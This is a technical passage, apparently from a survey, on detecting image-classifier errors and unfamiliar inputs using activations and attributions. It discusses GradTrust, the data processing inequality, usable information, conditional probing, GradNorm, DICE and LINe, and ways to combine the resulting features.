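A network with $N$ classes would need $N$ backward passes. Prabhushankar and AlRegib argue that in a well-trained network, a single pass with a label of all ones gives approximately the same information. The result is a table with one row for each activation and one column for each class, or 50 rows and 10 columns for their small digit network. They flatten this table into a list of 500 numbers, scale them to lie between −1 and 1, and feed them to a second network with three layers.

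Those 500 numbers are determined by only 60, because each is one of 50 activations multiplied by one of 10 numbers that describe how far a class's output is from its label. The full table would still have 768,000 entries for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, and Prabhushankar and AlRegib acknowledge that the method becomes impractical with many classes.

The second network predicts the image's class and replaces the base classifier's answer, so it isn't an error detector as defined here, and its results are classification accuracies. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, a ResNet-18 scored 91.02% by itself and 90.93% with the second network. Three larger networks showed equally small differences. The researchers had predicted this, because their analysis implies that the gradients add nothing new on familiar data.

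The gains appeared on damaged images, where accuracy across 19 types of corruption at five levels rose from 67.9% to 71.4%. The method helped most with blur and least with changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation. When the base network was already trained with AugMix, which gives strong protection against corruption, accuracy barely moved (89.85% to 89.89%), but the calibration error fell by 43%. The second network also detected unfamiliar textures better than the original, with an AUROC of 0.978 versus 0.886 using each network's maximum softmax probability. It did slightly worse on one collection of unfamiliar scenes.

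Someone could train the same second network on error labels instead of classes. The 2022 results suggest this might help on corrupted images, but they don't measure how well the network would rank right and wrong answers.

### A later score that does target errors

Two years later, the same researchers tested a related score, GradTrust, on a classifier's mistakes (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024, *Counterfactual Gradients-based Quantification of Prediction Trust in Neural Networks*). They give the image a false label that marks ten likely classes other than the one the network chose, then compute the gradients of the resulting loss in the final layer. They measure the variance of the gradients for each class and divide the largest variance by the average of the others to get the score. GradTrust needs no second network or calibration set.

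GradTrust was tested on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 14 networks. The measure was the area under the curve of accuracy against score percentile, where higher is better.

| Network | Maximum softmax probability | Margin over the runner-up | GradTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.0 | 83.9 | 91.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.6 | 85.7 | 92.2 |
| EfficientNet-v2 | 91.5 | 85.1 | 93.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 88.2 | 90.7 | 89.1 |
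| ViT-B/16 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 87.8 |

GradTrust beat the maximum softmax probability on all 14 networks and was the best method overall on nine, including most of the older ones. The simple margin was best on the other five, which include ViT-B/16 and two other transformers. Among the mistakes with a high softmax probability and a low GradTrust score, the researchers found many images with doubtful labels, such as a laptop, because the dataset has separate classes for laptops and notebook computers.

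One baseline, the negative log-likelihood, casts doubt on the size of these gains. It scored 85.4 on ResNet-18. If it is the negative logarithm of the chosen class's probability, it should rank the images in the reverse order of the maximum softmax probability and so get the same result, 79.0. Either the two scores come from different quantities or the curve depends on more than the ranking.

GradTrust is computed from gradients, but its score depends only on the logits. In the final layer, the gradient for each class is the same list of activations multiplied by a single number, which depends only on that class's logit and its false label. The variance for every class therefore contains the same factor from the activations, and this factor cancels when one variance is divided by the others. That would explain why GradTrust behaves much like the margin on newer networks. It also means that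 GradTrust's success is evidence for a better way of combining logits, not evidence that the network's internal values help.

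## Can attribution contain information that activations lack?

GradTrust uses gradients, but anyone with the logits can calculate its score. Similarly, a program that has a layer's activations and the network's weights can calculate that layer's attributions, so they give it no new information. This argument holds only under conditions that few real error detectors meet.

### The argument that it cannot

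A base classifier can be split at layer $L$. The layers up to $L$ turn the input into activations $h$, and the remaining layers turn $h$ into logits. The logits determine the predicted class, and therefore which output the attribution method explains. Ancona and colleagues point out that gradient-based attributions depend on the network's weights, its architecture and the input. For attributions to layer $L$, the input is $h$. The classifier's weights and architecture are fixed, and the baseline is usually a constant such as zero. The attributions are therefore a fixed function of the activations, $a = T(h)$.

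A combined detector computes an error score $D(h, a)$ from activations $h$ and attributions $a$. Since $a = T(h)$, this score equals $D(h, T(h))$, which depends on $h$ alone. An activation-only detector could match this score on every input, so if detectors can be any function, the best combined detector is no better than the best activation-only one.

Information theory has a general form of this result, the data processing inequality. The mutual information $I(E; h)$ measures how much knowing $h$ reduces uncertainty about another quantity, here the error label $E$. Processing $h$ can't increase it:

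$$I(E; T(h)) \le I(E; h), \qquad I(E; h, T(h)) = I(E; h)$$

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a matching result about accuracy for binary labels, such as the error label. An ideal classifier that knows all the true probabilities makes at least as many mistakes on processed data as on the original data.

Using attributions in place of activations can lose information. If a unit's weight for the predicted class is zero, its contribution is zero whatever its activation, so a detector given only contributions can't use that activation.

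### Where the conditions fail

Many detectors use pooled activations. In the radiograph study's DenseNet-121, pooling averages 102,400 numbers down to 1,024. An attribution map calculated from the full grid can differ between two images with identical averages. Using only some of the units also discards information. For example, 100 of ViT-B/16's 768 final activations are often not enough to determine the predicted class, but the contributions of those 100 units depend on that class.

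To determine the attributions, the activations must also include everything later layers use. The ViT-B/16 in the radiograph study processes each image as 401 lists of 768 numbers. Of these, 400 represent patches of the image, and one gathers information for the final scores. In a middle layer, that one list doesn't determine its own attributions, because later layers also use the other 400.

Attributions to an earlier layer or to the input can contain information that layer $L$ has discarded. Suppose a unit in layer $L$ adds two pixel values, and its weight for the predicted class is 1. Images with pixel values (3, 1) and (1, 3) both give an activation of 4, but their gradient × input attributions are (3, 1) and (1, 3).

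In all these cases, the activation-only detector could get the missing information from the full grid, the other 400 lists or the earlier layer, without using attribution. A gain over pooled activations would therefore show that pooling had discarded useful information, but not that attribution was the only way to recover it. If the detector takes the image as input and can compute any function, the original argument applies again, even to pixel attributions.

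### Usable information

The assumption that a detector can compute any function is the least realistic, and it can have strange consequences. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applies the data processing inequality to BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into lists of numbers. It proves that these lists contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does, and questions whether probing them makes sense as science. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accept the theorem but conclude that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, but someone without the key can use only the readable version.

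Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that reflects this difference. They start with a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of models that someone is allowed to use, such as all logistic models. Each model $f$ turns an input $x$ into a probability for every possible label $y$. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ is the lowest average loss that any model in the family can reach:

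$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty when the models receive $X$ instead of no input, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The model family $\mathcal{V}$ must allow a model to ignore its input, for example by setting some weights to zero. This ensures that usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, usable information equals mutual information, and processing the input can't increase it. With a smaller family, processing can increase usable information, as decrypting a message does for a human reader. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the case that matters most for probes, in which a representation encodes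 a label in a highly nonlinear way. The representation's mutual information with the label can then be high while the information usable by a linear model is low.

### A network with two units

A small example shows how attributions can help a linear detector. Two units with activations $h_1$ and $h_2$ feed two logits:

$$A = h_1 + 2h_2, \qquad B = -h_1 + 4h_2$$

The network receives four inputs and gets two of them wrong. Each contribution is an activation multiplied by its weight for the chosen class.

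| Activations | Logits A and B | Answer | Contributions $a_1$ and $a_2$ | $a_1 + a_2/3$ | Decision margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 6 and 0 | A, correct | 4 and 2 | 4.67 | 6 |
| (2, 5) | 12 and 18 | B, correct | −2 and 20 | 4.67 | 6 |
| (2, 1) | 4 and 2 | A, wrong | 2 and 2 | 2.67 | 2 |
| (4, 5) | 14 and 16 | B, wrong | −4 and 20 | 2.67 | 2 |

No straight line separates the errors from the correct answers by their activations. The two correct points lie at opposite corners of a rectangle and the two errors at the other corners, so both pairs have the same midpoint, (3, 3). A line that separated the pairs would need to have that midpoint on both sides, which is impossible. A straight line can separate them by their contributions. The sum $a_1 + a_2/3$ is 4.67 for both correct answers and 2.67 for both errors, so any threshold between these values works.

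If the four inputs are equally common and the detector is a logistic model, the activations provide 0 bits of usable information about errors and the contributions provide 1 bit, the maximum when half the predictions are wrong. The mutual information with errors is 1 bit in both cases, so attribution adds no information here but makes the existing information usable by the detector.

The detector can also get that bit without attribution. Let $s$ be 1 if the network chooses A and −1 if it chooses B, and multiply each activation by $s$. Then $s h_1 - s h_2$ is 3 for both correct answers and 1 for both errors. These products are interactions between the activations and the predicted class. Giving the detector $s$ as a third input instead doesn't help, because the correct points and the errors still share a midpoint.

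The decision margin is an even simpler predictor, at 6 for the correct answers and 2 for the errors. With two classes, the maximum softmax probability depends only on the margin, and is about 0.998 for the correct answers and 0.88 for the errors. This standard baseline therefore separates the two groups perfectly. A study that compared contributions only with a linear probe on activations would report a perfect gain from attribution, but only because the probe is a weak baseline.

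The same thing happens in large networks. For ViT-B/16's last layer, the contribution of unit $j$ to the predicted class $c$ is $W_{cj} h_j$. A linear probe that weights all contributions equally adds them up, and their total is the predicted class's logit minus its bias. A linear probe on the activations can compute the logit of any one fixed class, but not the logit of whichever class is predicted, because that class changes from image to image. Contributions therefore give a linear probe a confidence score that it can't compute from activations. If the attribution target is the difference between the top two logits, the contributions add up to the decision margin, apart from a difference in biases.

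Attribution may still have an advantage over the interactions because it needs fewer adjustable weights. On ImageNet, a probe on the contributions needs 768, while a probe with separate weights for each predicted class needs 768,000. The smaller probe uses the same weights for every class, and the classifier's own weights change their effect from class to class. This is efficient if units that matter more for a class are also more informative about errors in that class, which isn't guaranteed.

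### Conditional probing

The natural way to compare two kinds of feature is to fit a probe on each and subtract one result from the other. Hewitt and colleagues call this baselined probing and show that it can miss information that only one kind of feature contains. They imagine a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word's identity leaves it uncertain. Most words are unambiguous, so this representation predicts parts of speech worse than the word's identity does, and baselined probing gives a negative result even though the representation contains exactly the information that the word's identity lacks.

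Conditional probing gives the baseline features to both probes. If $B$ stands for the baseline features and $a$ for the attributions, the result is

$$\text{Perf}([B; a]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

Here the zeros take the place of the attributions, so that both probes have the same number of inputs. When performance is the negative of the average log loss, the difference estimates the conditional usable information:

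$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(a \to E \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(E \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(E \mid B, a)$$

An attribution-only detector could thus perform worse than an activation-only detector and still be worth adding to it.

The choice of method affected results on ELMo, an older language model with two layers above an input layer that represents each word separately. With the input layer as the baseline, baselined probing gave 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech in the first layer above it and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the difference between the layers, because much of the apparent decline came from losing information that the input layer already had.

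Whether attribution adds information depends on what the baseline $B$ contains. In the two-unit example, the contributions add 1 bit if $B$ is the two activations, and 0 bits if $B$ also includes the margin. A reported gain from attribution is therefore relative to a particular baseline and type of detector.

### A gain that gradients did not cause

Research on unfamiliar inputs provides a real case of misplaced credit. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) introduced GradNorm, a score based on the gradients of a loss that compares the classifier's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class. The paper describes the information in this score as coming solely from gradients. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, question this, using a formula from GradNorm's own inventors. With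 $C$ classes and the usual softmax, the last-layer version of the score is

$$\text{GradNorm}(x) = \Big(\sum_j |h_j|\Big)\sum_{k=1}^{C}\Big|\frac{1}{C} - p_k\Big|$$

This is the total size of the last activations multiplied by the distance of the class probabilities from uniform. Both factors can be computed from an ordinary forward pass.

Igoe and colleagues tested scores built from such parts with ImageNet as the familiar data and four other image collections as the unfamiliar data. The AUROC here measures how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar images, so it isn't a failure AUROC. Multiplying the total size of the activations by the energy score gave 0.879 without using gradients, while GradNorm, which uses them, averaged 0.864 and the maximum softmax probability averaged 0.792. GradNorm's advantage over the maximum softmax probability may therefore not come from gradients.

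On smaller datasets, GradNorm averaged 0.906, and its probability term alone did better, at 0.935. Using gradients from the whole network, which could in principle include information from earlier layers, lowered GradNorm's average to 0.892. Igoe and colleagues accept that gradients may contain useful information, but they think simpler calculations could provide anything the existing methods extract.

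### Few labelled examples

Even a detector from a flexible family has to learn from a limited calibration set, which is another reason why processing can help. Turgeman and Tirer study two equally common classes whose examples form round clusters in $d$ dimensions. Their classifier estimates the two centres from $N$ labelled examples per class and assigns each new example to the nearer centre. Its error rate is approximately

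$$Q\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{d}{2S} + 1\right) + \frac{d}{4SN^2}}}\right)$$

where $S$ measures how far apart the clusters are relative to their spread, and $Q(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. They then reduce the data to fewer dimensions in a way that keeps the full distance between the centres. For any finite $N$, this lowers the approximate error rate.

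With $S = 4$, the formula gives the following error rates. An ideal classifier would have an error rate of 2.3%.

| Labelled examples per class | 768 dimensions | 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12% | 3.1% |
| 5,000 | 2.4% | 2.3% |

An accurate classifier may make only about 50 errors on a calibration set, so the top row applies to many error detectors. A short list of attribution features could bring a similar benefit if it kept most of the information that distinguishes errors from correct answers. The theorem assumes a reduction that keeps all of this information, which is not guaranteed for attributions.

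Combined detectors also usually add attributions to the activations instead of replacing them, which increases the number of inputs. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, show that extra information can hurt performance when data are scarce. With very little training data, probes that received BERT's representations did worse than a model that ignored the text and used only the frequency of each label.

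Usable information doesn't include this effect, because its definition assumes someone can find the best model in the family. Pimentel and Cotterell therefore propose a measure that depends on the amount of data and can be negative. Xu and colleagues do bound the error from estimating usable information with a finite sample. The bound is larger for more complex families, and it typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

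### What a class activation map adds to the score

Many convolutional networks average each filter's grid and compute the logits directly from these averages. For such networks, the link between an attribution map and the class score is exact. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, define the class activation map for class $c$ by weighting each filter's activation at position $(u,v)$ by that filter's weight for the class:

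$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc}\, A_k(u,v)$$

If the grid has $n$ positions, the logit is

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{kc}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u,v} A_k(u,v)$$

Both sums are finite, so their order doesn't matter. Adding over filters first gives the map at each position, and adding over positions then gives

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = n\,(z_c - b_c)$$

Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero and add over positions instead of averaging, so the total of their class activation map equals the class score. With averaging, the total is the logit minus its bias, multiplied by the number of positions. On DenseNet-121's 10-by-10 grid, a logit that exceeds its bias by 0.5 therefore has a map that adds up to 50. In either case, a detector that already has the logit gains nothing from the map's total. Chapagai and colleagues describe the map as a spatial rearrangement of the evidence behind the score, not an independent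 measurement.

Grad-CAM on these networks is the same map divided by $n$, with negative values set to zero. Zeroing them breaks the equality, so the total of a Grad-CAM map, like a sum of absolute attributions, can show opposing evidence that cancels out in the logit.

The map's layout can show where the evidence lies, which neither the class score nor the pooled activations can determine. Swapping the activations of all 1,024 filters at one grid position with those at another would change the map but leave every filter's average the same, and therefore every logit, probability and margin.

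On radiographs, too, the location of attribution can be largely separate from confidence. Among findings that the classifiers reported as present, Chapagai and colleagues found rank correlations of at most 0.15 in absolute value between anatomical enrichment and the decision margin. For findings that DenseNet-121 reported as absent, enrichment correlated more strongly with the margin's distance from zero, between −0.36 and −0.50, so the two features overlap more there. A low correlation means that enrichment could add information about errors, but it doesn't show that it does, since a random number would also be uncorrelated with the margin.

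A detector that reads the full grid can calculate the map, because the weights $w_{kc}$ are fixed. The map is useful in practice because it reduces 102,400 activations to 100 values, using weights that the classifier learned from a training set much larger than the detector's calibration set. A calibration set with a few hundred errors might be enough to fit a detector on those 100 values, or on a single feature such as enrichment, but would be far too small for the full grid.

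## How are activation and attribution features weighted and combined?

An error detector that uses both activations and attributions must combine them into one confidence score. The options are to train one probe on all the features, multiply activations by gradients, use attributions to decide which activations matter, or compute a separate score from each kind of feature and combine the two. These methods differ in how much must be fitted to the calibration set, which may contain only a few dozen errors.

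### One probe on both lists

The simplest scheme places the attributions $a$ after the activations $h$ in one long list and fits a logistic model:

$$\hat c(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u\cdot h + v\cdot a + b)}}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the weights for activations and attributions. For the last layer of ViT-B/16, the model has 768 + 768 + 1 = 1,537 numbers to fit. (A later section covers anomaly detectors for language models that join features in this way.)

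The features first need a common scale. Standardisation subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If a unit's activation has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, an activation of 5 becomes 2. If an attribution's mean and standard deviation are both 0.001, an attribution of 0.004 becomes 3. The means and standard deviations should come from the calibration set, because the test images must stay unseen until the final evaluation.

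Scale matters because of regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[c_i \ln \hat c_i + (1-c_i)\ln(1-\hat c_i)\big] + \lambda\big(\lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2\big)$$

The label $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the weights closer to zero. Without standardisation, the attribution above would need a weight 1,500 times as large as the activation's to have the same effect, so the penalty would practically exclude it.

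Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. They divide the calibration set into, say, five parts, fit the probe on four and score it on the fifth, and repeat this with each part held out in turn for each candidate value. A fair comparison also requires choosing $\lambda$ separately for the activation-only probe, since the best penalty for 768 features may not be the best for 1,536.

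Doubling the number of features can make a mistake predictor much less accurate when it has few mistakes to learn from. By Turgeman and Tirer's formula, with 50 labelled examples per group, adding 768 features that contain nothing new to the original 768 raises the predictor's error rate from 12% to 18%. To bring it back to 12%, the attributions would have to raise $S$, the separation between the groups, from 4 to about 5.3. This would cut an ideal classifier's error rate from 2.3% to 1.1%, so the attributions would need to be very informative just to offset the harm from the extra features. With 5,000 examples per group, adding the uninformative features raises the error rate only from 2.4% to 2.5%. The formula assumes equally common groups and no regularisation, which would make these increases smaller.

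### What the fitted weights mean

When activations and attributions are correlated, as they usually are, the size of $v$ doesn't reliably measure how much attribution helps.

In the last layer, a unit's attribution for the class "jaguar" is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. If that weight is positive, standardising the activation and the attribution over the images that the base classifier labels "jaguar" makes them identical. A probe then makes the same predictions on these images with any two weights that sum to 1, such as 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2. The squared penalty is smallest when both weights are 0.5, so the attribution receives half the total weight although it adds no information.

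If the features are similar but not identical, chance largely determines how the probe divides the weight between them. One calibration set might give weights of 3 and −2, and another −1 and 2. (The next section describes a weight that changed sign between hospitals.) These weights also give different totals when the relationship between the features changes. When both features equal 2, each pair of weights gives a total of 2. If a new scanner lowers the second feature to 1, weights of 1 and 0 still give 2, but weights of 3 and −2 give 4.

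Conditional probing is a more reliable test. It compares probes fitted with and without the attributions, and the difference in their performance on test data is the incremental gain.

### Multiplying activation by gradient

A detector can use the product of each unit's activation and gradient as a single feature, which avoids doubling its inputs. The previous section showed how such products give a linear probe access to the predicted class's logit. But the detector can't recover the two factors from their product alone. An activation of 4 with a gradient of 0.5 gives the same product as an activation of 0.5 with a gradient of 4, even if one combination is common and the other almost never occurs.

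Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, built a detector on such products. They start from the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$, which measures how far the softmax probabilities $p$ are from equal probabilities of $1/C$ for all $C$ classes. They multiply each activation by the gradient of $D$ and squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s_j = \sigma\Big(h_j\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial h_j}\Big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha t}}$$

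The constant $\alpha$ sets how steeply $\sigma$ rises. The product inside the brackets can also be written in terms of the logits $z_k$:

$$h_j\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial h_j} = \sum_{k=1}^{C}\Big(h_j\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial h_j}\Big)\Big(p_k - \frac{1}{C}\Big)$$

The first factor is gradient × activation for class $k$. When the classifier assigns nearly all probability to one class, the sum is approximately the unit's contribution to that class minus its average contribution to all classes.

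The detector then checks how common each unit's state $s_j$ is among training images. It runs a sample of these images through the network, divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, and counts how many images fall into each bin for each unit. For a new image, a unit's coverage is the count in its bin divided by a required number, up to a maximum of 1. If the required number is 50 and 20 training images fell into the bin, the coverage is 0.4. The detector averages coverage over the units in each layer and adds up the averages to get the confidence score. The counting step needs no examples of errors, and 1,000 training images were enough for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

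Liu and colleagues tested which parts of the product matter. The table gives their results for separating ImageNet photographs from unfamiliar images. The AUROC and FPR95 values are computed with ImageNet photographs in place of right answers and unfamiliar images in place of wrong ones.

| Parts used | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.894 | 0.457 |
| Gradient of the logits | 0.641 | 0.842 |
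| Confidence term, $p_k - 1/C$ | 0.810 | 0.594 |
| Activation and gradient | 0.889 | 0.434 |
| Activation and confidence term | 0.895 | 0.447 |
| Gradient and confidence term | 0.879 | 0.493 |
| All three | 0.946 | 0.269 |

Activation and gradient together have a slightly lower AUROC than activation alone, although Liu and colleagues conclude that any combination improves on a single part. The large gain appears only when the product also includes the confidence term.

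This term may help because it measures the classifier's confidence and because it determines which class's contributions count. If removing it leaves an equal sum over all classes, the gradient is no longer specific to the predicted class, so the fourth row is a poor test of attribution. A version that used only the gradient of the predicted class's logit would separate these two explanations.

The method is sensitive to its settings. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 0.932 with $\alpha = 100$ to 0.860 with $\alpha = 500$ and 0.547 with $\alpha = 1000$. Liu and colleagues chose the settings on validation data that included unfamiliar images. Choosing them for an error detector would require labelled errors.

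Their method had the best average results of the 22 methods compared on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but its advantage was uneven. They also tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which are harder to tell from the training data. On these, the method had an average AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.906 for a nearest-neighbour score that uses only activations. For a CIFAR-100 classifier with photographs of places as the unfamiliar images, the method scored 0.731, below the 0.792 of the maximum softmax probability.

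Ordinary errors may also be harder for this method to detect. The bins combine training images of all classes, so a unit's state can have high coverage because it is common in images of leopards, even when the classifier has labelled the image "jaguar". Separate bins for each class would address this but need far more images, since 1,000 training images split among 1,000 classes would leave about one per class.

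### Attribution as weights in a distance

Attributions can also determine how much each unit counts in an activation-based distance:

$$D = \sum_j \omega_j d_j^2$$

Here $d_j$ is the standardised deviation of unit $j$ from its mean for the predicted class. The weight $\omega_j$ could be the unit's share of the total absolute attribution, averaged over training images of that class. Suppose three units have weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the classifier labels two photographs "jaguar".

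| Photograph | Deviations | Unweighted distance | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0, 1 | 9 + 0 + 1 = 10 | 0.9 + 0 + 0.3 = 1.2 |
| B | 1, 2, 1 | 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 | 0.1 + 2.4 + 0.3 = 2.8 |

Without weights, A looks more suspicious. With weights, B does, because its largest deviation is in the unit that contributes most to "jaguar" answers.

The new order is better if A's unusual unit is irrelevant to the answer. For example, the unit might respond to an odd-coloured sky, which rightly doesn't affect the classifier's answer. Using an unweighted distance would then mean withholding a correct answer because of the sky.

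The weighting can also give too little weight to units that help predict mistakes. A unit that responds to a damaged lens receives a low weight because it contributes almost nothing on ordinary jaguar photographs, but a deviation of 3 in that unit may be the clearest sign that a photograph is unreliable. The same applies to a unit that detects a feature of leopards and has little direct effect on the "jaguar" logit. Taking attributions from the difference between the top two logits would give the leopard unit more weight.

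Computing the weights from the current image can also discard evidence that a feature is missing. Suppose a unit has a mean activation of 4 on jaguars, with a standard deviation of 2, but is silent on the new photograph. Its standardized deviation is −2, which may indicate that an expected feature is missing. But gradient × activation is zero for a silent unit, so the deviation would get no weight. Averaging the weights over training images avoids this.

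A detector can keep both distances as features, so photograph A has the values 10 and 1.2, and photograph B has 6 and 2.8. The detector can then learn from the calibration set which kind of deviation predicts errors.

### Keeping only the units that contribute

The simplest weights are 0 and 1, which keep some parts of the network and drop the rest. Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, apply them to the final layer. They measure the average contribution of each unit $j$ to each class $k$ over the training images:

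$$V_{jk} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_{kj}\,h_j(x_i)$$

The method scores each connection by $V_{jk}$, which is the fixed weight $W_{kj}$ multiplied by the unit's average activation. It keeps the connections with the largest values of $V$, sets the other weights to zero, and computes the energy score from the resulting logits. It keeps the same connections for every image. The base classifier still uses all its weights to give its answer, so its accuracy doesn't change.

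DICE is meant to reduce noise by removing the contributions of units that normally contribute little to a logit. Unfamiliar images activate many of these units, and their contributions vary widely from image to image. If the contributions are independent, removing them lowers the logit's variance by the sum of their variances. The scores of unfamiliar images then spread less and overlap less with those of familiar ones.

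On ImageNet, Sun and Li compared several ways of choosing which 30% of connections to keep. AUROC and FPR95 again measure how well familiar images are separated from unfamiliar ones.

| Connections kept | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.862 | 0.584 |
| Random | 0.766 | 0.763 |
| Largest weights, ignoring sign | 0.871 | 0.528 |
| Largest average contributions (DICE) | 0.908 | 0.348 |

The last two rows suggest that considering activations as well as weights helps, but the methods also treat negative values differently. Ranking by size keeps large negative weights, while DICE drops them. Sun and Li attribute much of the damage to these weights. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, keeping both the largest and the smallest contributions gave an FPR95 of 0.599, compared with 0.497 for the largest alone.

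Dropping negative contributions could hurt error detection, because they are evidence against a class. A leopard photograph misclassified as "jaguar" may produce normal positive evidence for "jaguar" but unusual evidence against it.

*LINe* (Ahn, Park and Kim, 2023) selects units separately for each class. It scores each unit by the absolute value of gradient × activation, used to approximate the unit's Shapley value, averaged over training images of that class. For a new image, the detector keeps only the top-scoring units for the predicted class. A second filter removes individual weights. The detector also caps large activations at a fixed value, so that many moderately active units count for more than a few extreme ones.

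The capping comes from ReAct, an earlier method that uses only activations. Its results allow a comparison of activation capping, contribution-based selection and both together. The table gives the average AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images, with a DenseNet in every case.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.925 | 0.744 |
| Energy score | 0.946 | 0.812 |
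| ReAct (caps activations) | 0.950 | 0.845 |
| DICE (selects by contribution) | 0.952 | 0.872 |
| DICE and ReAct | 0.966 | 0.851 |
| LINe | 0.970 | 0.887 |

Combining DICE with ReAct helped on CIFAR-10 but did worse than DICE alone on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, Sun and Li report 0.930 for ReAct, 0.908 for DICE and 0.934 for both, so adding DICE's selection by contribution to ReAct's capping gained only 0.004. LINe improved on the combination by 0.036 on CIFAR-100 and 0.004 on CIFAR-10. The larger gain on CIFAR-100 may mean class-specific selection is more useful with more classes, although LINe also measures contributions differently.

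The advantage of DICE also depends on the network. Liu and colleagues report benchmark results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in which DICE had a lower average AUROC (0.842) than the maximum softmax probability (0.907), whereas DICE did better in the table.

*Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients alone to choose which weights to remove. They average the absolute gradient of the energy score with respect to each weight over the training images. Unlike DICE and LINe, their method removes the weights with the largest averages as well as those with the smallest. They argue that weights with almost no effect are redundant and that those with extreme effects make the network generalise worse. They report that removing a few of the most sensitive weights helps, but removing many hurts. On ImageNet, the method reduced FPR95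 by 32.5 percentage points from their baseline.

For the final layer, the gradient of the energy score with respect to the weight from unit $j$ to class $k$ has the absolute value $p_k|h_j|$. Chen and colleagues define a unit's sensitivity as the average over its connections. Because the probabilities sum to one, this average is the unit's mean absolute activation divided by the number of classes. Ranking final-layer units by this measure therefore gives the same order as ranking them by mean absolute activation. The ranking of individual weights also depends on the class probabilities, which a forward pass already provides.

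All four methods were designed for out-of-distribution detection, and the results above measure only that task, so they don't show that weighting by attribution helps predict errors on familiar images. DICE, LINe and Chen and colleagues' method also use the energy score, which did much worse than the maximum softmax probability when Zhu and colleagues tested both on such errors. The argument about noise may not apply to these errors either, since a leopard that looks like a jaguar can activate the usual jaguar units.

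### One set of weights or one per class

Units often matter for only one class. Lundstrom and colleagues ranked the units of their Mars rover network separately for each of five image classes. Most of the units that ranked in the top 5% for any class did so for only one. A single set of weights for all classes averages over these differences, so a unit that is vital for only one of a thousand classes gets almost no weight.

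Per-class weights are affordable when they come from attributions on the training data, as in LINe, because that data is plentiful and the weights require no errors. Fitting them to errors is much harder. The almost 12,000 ImageNet errors of Zhu and colleagues' ResNet-50 come to only about 12 per class, far too few to fit hundreds of weights. A compromise is to mix the two:

$$\omega_j = \rho\,\omega_j^{(c)} + (1-\rho)\,\omega_j^{\text{global}}$$

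where $\omega_j^{(c)}$ is the weight for predicted class $c$. The calibration set then has to determine only the mixing share $\rho$.

Per-class weights also depend on the predicted class, which is wrong whenever the classifier makes a mistake. If the classifier labels a leopard "jaguar", the detector uses the jaguar weights, so it checks whether the evidence for "jaguar" is normal but may ignore the units that respond to leopards.

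Layers can have separate weights too. Liu and colleagues tried random weights for four layers on CIFAR-10 and kept the set that performed best on validation data, which raised the average AUROC from 0.946 to 0.958. They observe that deeper layers should often get more weight, but their best set gave 0.4 to both the deepest and shallowest layers and 0.8 to the second-deepest.

### Fusing two scores

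Another scheme first computes one confidence score from activations, $s_h$, and one from attributions, $s_a$. A logistic model then combines them:

$$\hat c(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 s_h + \beta_2 s_a)}}$$

This model has only three parameters, so a few dozen errors may be enough to fit it. Suppose the fitted values are $\beta_0 = 1$, $\beta_1 = 1.5$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$, and an image has an activation score of −1. If its attribution score is 1, the exponent is zero and the confidence is 0.5. If its attribution score is −2, the confidence falls to 0.18.

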